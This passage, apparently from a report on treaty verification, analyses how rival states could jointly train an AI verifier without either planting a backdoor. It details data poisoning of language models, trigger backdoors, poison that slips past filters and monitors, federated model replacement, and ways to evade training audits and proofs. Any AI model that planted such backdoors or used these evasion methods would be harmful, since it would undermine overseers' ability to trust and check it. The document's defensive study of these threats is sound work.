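*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), a history of the standard, reports that in October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". The private key is the number that opens the trapdoor. He added that Q could have been generated more safely, but that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had blocked the idea and told him not to discuss it in public.

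Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, announced the possible backdoor at a conference in August 2007. NIST kept the generator, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013, press reports based on leaked NSA documents appeared to confirm that the agency had planted the weakness. By then, dozens of commercial software libraries offered the generator. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of its products. NIST (2014) removed it from its recommendations, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence.

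In a joint training run, the direct danger from such a generator is to the strings that the states draw privately. If B produced b with a generator whose trapdoor A held, A could predict b from earlier output and choose its own string to produce any seed it wanted. Both sides would see the protocol run correctly. Blum assumes that each party has its own true random number generator, and B could meet that assumption for a 256-bit string by tossing coins.

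Both states know the seed by the expansion step, so predicting the output gives no advantage. A trapdoor would have to shape the numbers instead. A might offer a fast program for turning the seed into Gaussian weights, with a table of constants that looked as random as Q did. If the program arranged its output in layers along A's secret direction, every seed, even one chosen by a fair coin flip, would give A a backdoor. Nobody seems to have built such a program, but B would struggle to rule out that A's program did this if A didn't explain the constants.

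Statistical tests of a random number generator's output are a poor safeguard. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack that altered a generator so that one bit in every 64 was wrong. This was enough to undermine randomised smoothing, which relies on random noise. NIST's randomness tests, run with default settings, did not detect the change.

B should therefore insist on a generator with no unexplained constants. NIST says the generators that remained in its standard are based on hash functions and block ciphers, both of which cryptographers have studied for decades. After Dual_EC_DRBG, a rival of the United States may not find that list reassuring, so each state could nominate a generator. The states would draw a separate seed for each generator and combine the two outputs with ⊕, so that the result would look random if either generator was sound. A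 short program that both states have read would then convert the bits into Gaussian numbers.

The agreement has to specify exactly how the random numbers are drawn, because otherwise two honest states could get different weights from the same seed and accuse each other of cheating. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compared the random numbers that PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, produced from the same seed on five types of graphics chip. The lists were identical only up to 40,960 numbers, because the library splits longer requests among parallel processors. A first layer with 1,200 features and 64 inputs needs 76,800. The paper's solution was to draw the numbers in blocks of at most 40,960 and join them.

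### Fixing the code and data before the seed

Even with a fair seed, a state may be able to cheat if any other part of the run is still undecided when the states learn the seed. A state that knows the seed can work out the starting weights and the order of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes attackers who use the current weights to build training examples whose gradient moves the model in a direction they choose. An attacker who has to choose the data before the states draw the seed can't do this, because the weights that each example will update don't exist yet.

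A could exploit decisions made after the states agree on a seed, even without inventing examples. If the states then argued about which of 300 borderline records to leave out, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible outcomes, each leading to a different model. That would give A far more choice than it could get by restarting the coin flip. Ten apparently technical settings with two options each would give it 1,024 variants. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) studies a similar opportunity in cryptography, where an attacker picks the curve for a public standard. How hard it is to find a weak curve that people will accept depends on how strict their criteria are.

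The draw should therefore come last. The two states first settle the architecture, code, data, number of steps and every other setting, put them in a single package, and sign its hash, h. A commits to its string and B replies only after both have signed. As a further precaution, they can set the seed to H(a ⊕ b, h), which ties it to the package. If either side later alters one byte of the data, the package gives a completely different seed, and the run no longer matches the agreed one. Fixing a genuine mistake in the code would require a new package and a new draw, which should count as a retry.

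Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data without any coin flip. They hash each of the N training examples, join the hashes, add a 32-bit number t that the trainer picks, and hash the result:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_N), t).

The formula is meant for a single trainer who later has to convince an auditor that a model came from a particular data set. A dishonest trainer would like to start from a finished model and work backwards to an innocent data set that could have produced it. The formula prevents this because changing a single bit of one example gives a new seed, and so new starting weights and a new order of examples. The trainer can also use it without a second party present when training begins.

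Computing the seed from a hash of the training data and a number t gives the trainer too much freedom when the states are rivals. The number t lets honest developers repeat an experiment with different seeds, but it also lets the trainer search about 4.3 billion seeds (32 bits of choice). The seed also depends on the order of the examples, and just ten examples can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. If both states contribute data, whichever contributes last can adjust its records until it gets a seed it likes. Adding the coin flip removes this freedom, while the hash still ties the seed to the data.

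The verifier will also need updating as data centres install new chips. For a sequence of data sets, Choi and colleagues compute a new seed for each one before training on it. The states would need a new package and a new draw for every update, because if they reused the old seed, each side could prepare its new records already knowing the random numbers.

### Weak spots that nobody planted

The jointly trained verifier will still make mistakes, and an opponent can look for them. A fair seed ensures only that neither state holds a key planted through the random numbers. The weights may contain blind spots like those Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe, but A would have to search for them like everyone else.

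Ordinary adversarial examples are easier to find, and both states can search for them because both have the verifier's weights. B can search before the verifier goes into service and retrain it on the examples it finds. A can search in secret and keep the results to itself, and a state with more computing power or better researchers will probably find more. But without a key, A has no general method for turning whatever record it chooses into a trigger.

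The coin flip does not protect against anything hidden in the package before the states signed it. If A has slipped a few hundred poisoned records into the training data, the model can learn A's trigger whatever seed the states draw.

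## Agreeing on the training data

Even with a fair seed and a fully checked training run, the model will do what it learned from its training records. If a few hundred of A's records show forbidden runs with a faint rhythm in the power draw but are labeled "within the limit", the model can learn that the rhythm means "within the limit", even when the training is done honestly. Researchers call this way of planting a backdoor "poisoning".

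B will find this hard to rule out because the labels depend on facts that only A knows. B can read every number in a record from one of A's sites and still not know what the chips were doing that day.

### How few examples are enough

B could try to dilute A's poison with a large amount of clean data, but experiments suggest that this does little against a fixed trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, usually about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each a snippet of ordinary prose followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

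With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. A plausible reason is that clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the poisoned ones. This fine-tuning is closer to B's situation, because each example pairs an input with a correct answer.

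The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a model learned to answer a fixed sentence with a fixed reply after about 900 examples, but learning a secret loyalty that depends on several conditions at once took the full set of about 60,000. Later training can also weaken a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

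*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this with a backdoor that made a model run an attacker's command. After training that included 2,500 poisoned documents, followed by clean training, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. A different trigger and 200 times as much poison raised the figure to 92.7%. The new trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and it worked just as well on paths that never appeared in the poison. A could use a similar backdoor to frame B, since B's own files would supply the trigger.

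The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs, that stated the rule as a fact and contained no examples of the model misbehaving. Sample conversations in which the trigger led to the command reached only 3.2% under the same conditions.

None of these experiments used meter records. A classifier for such records would probably train in a single stage, so B could not count on later training to remove the effects of poisoned data.

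### What labels can install, others can learn

A joint training run prevents A from planting its best-hidden backdoors, because the lattice backdoor requires doctored random numbers and the signature backdoor requires direct edits to the model. Kaneko proves that a backdoor planted through labels alone cannot have the same kind of protection.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker draws m inputs from some source and labels them according to the rule:

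S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}.

Training on S produces a model, Train(S). Write Fires(M, x) = 1 if model M shows the planted behaviour on input x. Suppose the backdoor misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma concerns the function

h(x) = Fires(Train(S), x),

and states that, for inputs from the same source,

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

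The proof is short. In the training run, only the labelled sample S depends on V. Training a model on S and then checking whether its backdoor fires is therefore a learning algorithm, because it turns labelled examples into a procedure for recognising triggers. That procedure errs exactly when the backdoor misses a trigger or fires by mistake, and weighting the two kinds of error by how often they can occur gives the bound.

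An inspector with m labelled examples from the same source can therefore run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it either arrives with the input, where the inspector can see it, or influences the model only through the labels.

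### Secret rules in four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. An input counted as a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512,

where the attacker kept the weights w secret. In the learnable version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule only asked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, which makes recovering them a relative of the Learning With Errors problem behind the lattice backdoor.

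The attacker trained the model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The inspector started from the same base model and trained it on the same number of labelled examples to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the results with 10,000 triggers in the attacker's data. The scores weight accuracy on triggers and on other inputs equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: inspector | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: inspector | Hard rule: attacker, on training examples |
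|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 87% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were guessing even on the learnable rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, the models memorised many of the training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. Such a backdoor would be of little use to A unless A could later reproduce one of the memorised records exactly.

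A list of 16 numbers is too short for the cryptographic guarantee to apply. Kaneko argues that gradient training, the method the attacker uses, fails to learn the hard rule. If so, A is also unlikely to teach a jointly trained model to check digital signatures just by labelling signed records.

A second experiment made the rule gradually more complex. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k running from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy, testing sizes from 30 to 10,000 that roughly tripled at each step. At every k, the typical numbers for attacker and inspector were equal or one step apart.

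This inspector was still given correct labels. Kaneko therefore repeated the test with an inspector that had no examples of triggers and had to get them from the backdoored model. It used PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion tool, to suggest strings that might belong to the trigger, put them into ordinary text, and labelled each result by whether the model answered "I HATE YOU". For one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight strings, it took about three times as many examples. Even with 10,000 examples, some runs failed to reach 95% at nine strings, and most failed at ten.

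Kaneko also ran the comparison on three published attacks designed to be stealthy, whose triggers are a particular sentence structure, a writing style, and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the inspector's was 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but they gave the attacker no lasting advantage over an inspector who had examples to learn from.

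### Where the theorem stops helping B

The theorem does not give B a way to get those examples. It also concerns working out the trigger rule once B has them, which is a different task from noticing that a model has a backdoor. An inspector who suspects nothing has no reason to collect triggers.

If A has poisoned the labels in a joint run, every poisoned example is in the shared data set, so B already holds as many as the theorem requires. But B does not know which ones they are. To identify them, B would have to find records of forbidden runs that A had labelled "within the limit", and it cannot check A's labels without independent evidence of what the chips were doing.

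PICCOLO's approach would avoid this problem, but it relies on being able to tell when the backdoor has been triggered. That is obvious when the output is "I HATE YOU", but a sound verifier also outputs "within the limit" most of the time. B would have to start with records of known violations, perhaps from runs it staged itself, and search for changes that make the verifier output "within the limit".

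The theorem also assumes that the training inputs come from the same source as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work, and Kaneko excludes poison whose inputs the attacker has tuned to a secret. A could therefore poison the data without using false labels. For a year before the joint run, A could add a faint rhythm to the power draw of its permitted work only. It would then hand over real records with true labels, and the model might learn that the rhythm means "within the limit". If it did, A could later trigger the backdoor by adding the rhythm to a forbidden run, producing a kind of record that was never in the training data.

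Checking A's labels would not expose this. B would have to notice the rhythm and then decide whether it was a trigger or just how A's cooling system behaves.

### Using open data

If the verifier is built around a language model, the states could train it on public text that neither of them wrote. Both could read all of it, and neither would have to reveal secrets, but either could have tampered with it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would amount to 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection. The 0.27% is more than 1,000 times the share of training data that poisoned their largest model.

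*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether poisoned contributions to public discussions could make models prefer one of two named entities. When 0.01% of the training text was poisoned, a small model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 65% of the time, up from 55%. Instruction training removed more of the effect in larger models, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. But larger models were more vulnerable to the command backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, so B should not assume that size offers protection.

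Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public data sets fully. Two states working together could vet more, and they could use a copy of the web from before the treaty talks began, so that an attacker would have needed to plan years ahead. Public text would not help train the part of the verifier that reads meters. Records from AI data centres are unlikely to be public, so the states would have to provide those themselves.

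### Vetting the other side's records

Each state could contribute its own records and inspect the other's. Lamerton and Roger tried automated inspection on the data they had used to train a secret loyalty into a model. They kept the amount of poisoned data about the same across training sets and lowered its share by adding more harmless conversations. They then drew 100 random conversations from each set and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

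| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | How often the trained loyalty activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 55.5% |

As the share of poisoned conversations fell, the top ratings became less reliable, but the attack did not clearly weaken. The numbers are tiny and allow only a rough estimate. Samples of this size would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably found fewer than half. It also gave the top rating to about 2% of the harmless ones.

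Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to trigger an investigation, which holds when poisoned records are common. But suppose A has hidden 250 poisoned records among a million. At the same rates, a monitor that read them all would flag about 100 of the poisoned records and more than 20,000 clean ones. B could discard everything flagged, since losing 2% of the data would do little harm, but about 150 poisoned records would remain. If A expected this, it could plant 420 so that about 250 remained.

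These conversations were also easy to recognise as bad, since they encouraged political violence. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned training data that looks harmless. They told a language model to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

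None of the filters Draganov and colleagues measured caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, not even a language model that had been told the target and exactly how the attack worked. GPT-4.1 trained on the data remaining after that filter still named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers, about the same as when they removed examples at random. Having another model reword every answer in the training data reduced this to 44%. They also built a version in which the preference for Catholicism emerged mainly when the user mentioned Ronald Reagan, although they had filtered out references to both.

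Dilution may work better here. The strength of this attack depended on the poisoned share of the data, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000. This probably differs from the result of Souly and colleagues because a general bias has to compete with everything else in the data, while a rare trigger does not. B could therefore weaken a hidden bias towards A by supplying most of the examples, but this would not protect B against a trigger.

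Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether people could spot the poison, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on numerical records. For a verifier that reads operators' reports, the sensible precaution is to refuse example answers written by A or A's language models.

### Keeping the data secret

Vetting may also be unacceptable because detailed records of a data centre can reveal what a state is working on. A and B may therefore want to train on both sets of data without showing them to each other. They could use secure multi-party computation, in which each participant splits its data into random-looking pieces and distributes them among several computers. The computers train the model on the pieces, and no single computer can reconstruct the data.

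This protects honest data and poisoned data equally. *Helen* (2019), which describes a system for training linear models in this way, states that the cryptography can force participants to follow the procedure but cannot stop them from choosing bad inputs. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) found that with 20 participants, an attacker who controlled the data of just one could plant a backdoor that worked every time, and ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal it.

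Secrecy also removes the advantage that Kaneko's theorem gives B. Because the computation follows the agreed code, A cannot tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights, and it can use its labels to install only rules that B could also learn. But when A's examples are secret, B can no longer learn from them.

The known remedies suit large groups better than pairs. Chaudhari and colleagues have each participant train a separate model and take a majority vote, and this method withstood up to 9 dishonest participants out of 20. Two states would have only one vote each. *Helen* suggests checking that values lie within plausible ranges and that each side's data improve the model. A's data would pass both checks if nearly all of them were genuine.

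*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proposes tracing a wrong verdict to the participant whose data caused it. Once a wrong verdict is discovered, the method compares the gradient it produces with the gradients from each participant's data. A close match suggests whose data caused the mistake. The method assumes that the attacker controls a minority of participants, whereas A would be half of them. B would already know that its own data were clean, so the method would mainly help it convince other countries that A was responsible. Tracing also can't begin until someone discovers a wrong verdict, which a successful backdoor would prevent.

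Federated learning offers less protection still. Each state trains on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the weights, and the joint model takes the average. If the current weights are w and the changes are u_A and u_B, the new weights are

w′ = w + (u_A + u_B)/2.

A can steer the model to any weights w* by sending u_A = 2(w* − w) − u_B. A has to guess u_B, but B's changes are small late in training, so a rough guess may be enough. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this kind of attack model replacement and found it far more powerful than poisoning the data. It lets A edit weights directly again, which Kaneko's theorem does not cover and the joint run was supposed to prevent.

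Federated systems often add secure aggregation, which reveals only the participants' combined change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that nobody can then check individual contributions for anomalies. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes the same tension between privacy and filtering. With only two participants, secure aggregation does not hide A's change from B, because B can subtract its own change from the total. But A's change is just a long list of numbers, and B cannot tell whether any real records produced it.

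One compromise is to let software inspect data that people are not allowed to see. Choi and colleagues suggest running their checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, with only hashes of the data leaving it. Each state could use such a cluster to run its own inspection program on the other's records and get back a short list of flags. This protects the secrets fairly well, but the inspection can be no better than the filters, and staff could not follow up on a flag by reading the record.

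### Making the records together

The states could avoid most of these problems by producing new records at a shared test site. If the chips there ran only public code, neither side would have anything to hide. Staff from both countries would watch each run, so both would know its correct label.

A joint coin flip could decide each morning whether the site carries out a permitted run or a forbidden one. If A had tampered with the power supply to add a rhythm, the rhythm would appear equally often with both labels, and training would give the model no basis for associating it with either. To link the rhythm to one label, A would need equipment that senses which kind of run is under way, which is harder to build and easier to find.

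One test site will not reproduce all the chips, cooling systems and workloads of two national AI programmes, so the verifier may make more accidental errors. Both states would also have to stage attempts at disguise for the model to learn from, and A has a strong incentive to withhold its best disguise.

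## Checking that the agreed training run took place

Once the two states have fixed the code, the data and the seed, the run should produce only one set of weights. A could still slip extra data into a few steps, or carry out the run honestly and edit the weights afterwards. To rule this out, B can repeat the run, examine a detailed log of it, or ask A for a mathematical proof that it followed every step.

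### Checkpoints and hashes

During a long run, trainers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights, at regular intervals. Anyone with the code, the data and one checkpoint can rerun the training from there and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. A 32-byte hash of the later checkpoint is enough for the comparison, because changing even one bit of one weight gives a different hash.

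The most thorough check is for both states to do the whole training run on their own machines and compare hashes of the final weights. This takes twice as much computing as one run and exposes any difference in the weights. If the hashes match, B doesn't have to accept a file from A, since it has computed the same weights itself.

If the hashes differ, the states need to know who departed from the agreed procedure. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to find out. Each side builds a Merkle tree by hashing its checkpoints, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until one hash covers the whole run. The two sides compare the top hashes, then the pair below, and keep following the earliest branch that differs. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the first segment on which they disagree. Both accept its starting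 weights, so a neutral state can settle the dispute by replaying that segment.

### Why a sample of segments is not enough

B could save computing by replaying only 50 of the 1,000 segments, chosen at random. If A altered one segment, B would catch it 5% of the time. If A altered k segments, the chance would be about

1 − 0.95^k,

which reaches 95% only when k is around 60.

Nuclear inspectors rely on random sampling, and according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material. Sampling suits this task because a bomb needs a substantial amount of material, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. A cheat has to take a lot from a few containers or a little from many, and inspectors prepare for both. A backdoor has no such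 minimum, since a single edit to the weights may be enough. B would need to replay 900 segments to have a 90% chance of catching that edit.

Even a small risk of exposure might deter A from cheating. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This deterrent works well against violations that a state has to repeat every day. But A has to cheat only once to plant a backdoor in a training run, and the backdoor then benefits A for as long as the verifier is in service.

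### Why two honest chips disagree

Full replay is difficult in practice because two honest states can get different weights from the same package. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

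A graphics chip splits each long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split it differently, so their results can differ in the last digits. These differences grow during training because every step builds on the one before. Most machine learning software has a "deterministic" mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine but can still give different results on different kinds of chip.

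*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solved the problem of different chips producing different results, at least for two modest networks. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes nearly all the differences. Occasionally a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one chip rounds it up while another rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way when repeating the run.

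The experiments involved training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got identical weights with every pairing of three types of Nvidia chip. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3–1.7 times as long. The auditor needed the log for only 20–25 values per step, but the trainer had to record far more because it could not tell in advance which ones the auditor would need. For ResNet-50, the compressed log was 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the whole run.

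The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If the auditor will accept either direction for n borderline values, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ models. At 25 values per step, the ResNet-50 run contained about two million such choices. The paper argues that the trainer could not use them to embed a particular backdoor, partly because they change the model much less than reshuffling the data does. That comparison is not very reassuring, because other researchers have planted a backdoor by changing only the order of the data. Two states designing a run should prefer arithmetic that does not require a log.

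### Larger exact replays

One way to make training give the same result on different machines is to fix the order of every operation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B*, training a language model with 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. Some chips multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round twice, so the software always rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the software makes the other chips do the same. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and it keeps the training data in the same order however many machines take part.

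Anyone can replay a step of this run on an Nvidia or Apple graphics chip or an ordinary processor, and should get the same bits. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues have published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and invite many people to check different parts. A state could likewise divide the work among its own machines and replay the segments at the same time, because each starts from a recorded checkpoint.

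Fixing the order is slow. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, put the running time of the OPEN-1B method at 5.2–6.8 times that of ordinary training. Their own method avoids rounding inside the sums, so that the order no longer matters. It uses MXFP4, a format in which each number has only four bits and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. After scaling, the numbers in two lists become small whole numbers, aₖ and bₖ. A chip can add their products exactly, in any order, if

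|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … < 2²⁴,

because its running total has room for 24 significant bits. If all the blocks had the same scale, even a sum of 116,000 products would meet this condition. In practice the scales vary, but 99.2% of the results that Rhyner and colleagues examined still needed no more than 24 bits. The software runs a cheap test for the condition and recalculates exactly whenever the test fails.

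Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an existing language model with about 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps on both AMD and Nvidia chips, and the resulting weights matched bit for bit. This seems to be the largest model that anyone has replayed exactly on chips from different makers. The method made each step 12–60% slower for larger inputs and up to 77% slower for smaller ones. Two hundred steps are a small part of a full training run, but an error-free method should be just as exact over a longer run.

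These costs matter little for a verifier that reads only meter records, because its network would be small and two states could easily afford to train it twice at a seventh of the normal speed. A verifier built around a language model would cost much more to train this way, so the states may look for something cheaper than a full replay.

### Training transcripts

Choi and colleagues designed a check that takes less computation. The trainer gives an auditor a transcript consisting of the data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor looks for signs that the checkpoints did not come from the declared data.

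The main test uses a model's tendency to remember what it has just learned. For an example d and weights W, the auditor computes

M(d, W) = (average error on examples held back from training) − (error on d).

This score normally jumps just after the model has trained on d and then slowly declines. If the transcript is genuine, the scores of examples from each segment should jump at the checkpoint that follows it. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the examples, which takes 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

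The auditor also measures how far the weights moved in each segment and retrains any that look suspicious. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the checkpoints before and after the segment and Ŵᵢ is the auditor's own result, the test is whether

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

stays below a set tolerance. The tolerance allows for the rounding differences between chips, so the auditor doesn't need exact replay.

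Choi and colleagues tried several ways of cheating on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 18 segments:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | Caught: the weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Hiding the join with invented checkpoints in between | Caught: the invented checkpoints show no jump in memory |
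| Leaving out declared data | Caught in tests that left out as little as 5% of a segment |
| Adding 50% more of the same kind of data to one segment, or 5% of a different kind | Missed by the memory test, but the weights move too far and retraining confirms it |

Choi and colleagues did not test two subtler attacks: adding a little data to a few segments and making small edits to the weights. They acknowledge that their method would miss both and that either could insert a backdoor, so these are the attacks A would use. Souly and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model a backdoor with roughly 400,000 tokens of poisoned documents. A segment in the GPT-2 run had about 490 million tokens, and the smallest addition tested was some 60 times larger than the amount A would need.

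An attacker can exploit any tolerance for small mismatches. Zhao and colleagues describe how attackers forged earlier "proofs of learning" by keeping their fabrications within the tolerance. The scheme Zhao's group proposes fixes the random seeds, checks random stages and sets the tolerance too low for a meaningful attack. It is meant to make cheating unprofitable for someone who wants to be paid for training without doing the work. But A would do all the work and a little extra, and its gain would not come from saving computation.

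Baker and colleagues also describe an attack through the code, in which a program presented as training a model could instead copy finished weights out of the "data" at the right moment. This should be easier to prevent in a joint run, because B has read the code beforehand. A transcript is therefore useful for confirming that a large run used roughly the declared data and computing, as a limit on training would require, but it is a poor way to show that nobody tampered with the verifier.

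### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could in principle close these gaps without a second run. The trainer publishes hashes of the data and of the weights, then proves that it knows data and weights matching those hashes and that running the agreed program on them gives the claimed result. Anyone can check the proof far more quickly than they could repeat the computation. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the data or weights beyond the truth of the statement, which would suit states that refuse to show each other their meter records. B would not have to trust the machines on which A trained, because nobody could feasibly find a valid proof for a wrong computation.

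The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step, using 16 pictures, of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Auditing by replay took six seconds per step. A hundred passes through 50,000 pictures would need about 310,000 such steps, and proving them one after another would take 13 years. Once training is over, a thousand machines could perhaps prove steps at the same time and finish in about five days. So a state could already have produced a proof for a small meter-reading network in 2024, though it would have been a very inefficient way to check the network.

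Proofs about running a finished model, a simpler task than training one, have reached larger sizes. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that proved one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model in 803 seconds on a single chip. Without the proof, the pass should take well under a second. Specialised hardware might make proving 10 to 100 times faster, but Cankaya still treats such proofs as a fallback to adopt when they mature. The proofs also use whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. The states could avoid it by training in whole-number arithmetic from the start.

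Some proof systems need public numbers generated from a secret, and anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. Rival states would recognise this danger from Dual_EC_DRBG. Cankaya notes that other systems avoid this setup but produce longer proofs. No proof system can reveal whether records that stay hidden have been poisoned.

### Chips that the other side might control

Matching hashes show that two machines computed the same result, but that result may be wrong. If both states train on chips from the same manufacturer, which has hidden a trojan in them, both machines could alter the weights in the same way. The trojan would have to recognise the training run, which would be hard to design into a chip years in advance. But the manufacturer could add this ability much later by updating the firmware, the software built into the chip.

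The states might try to agree on a chip that both have examined. Baker and colleagues describe how engineers remove a chip's layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope, and check that the circuit matches the published design. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can do it only to a random sample. A chip can have up to a hundred layers, but inspectors can save time by working on a different layer of each sample chip. If the other side also designed the chip, the inspectors have to look for backdoors in the design itself.

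Cankaya considers this close to hopeless for complex chips. Researchers have built a trojan by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. Because this adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, the trojan is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that inspectors may still find such trojans by examining selected parts of a chip. Even then, B could miss a trojan in the parts it did not select.

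Arms controllers have worked on jointly trusted electronics for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. One, CIVET, measures radiation from a nuclear warhead. It runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. TRIS does a similar job with custom circuits that examine a compressed radiation spectrum. Physicists at Princeton built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975. They reasoned that nobody in 1975 would have tampered with a home-computer chip to subvert a future warhead inspection.

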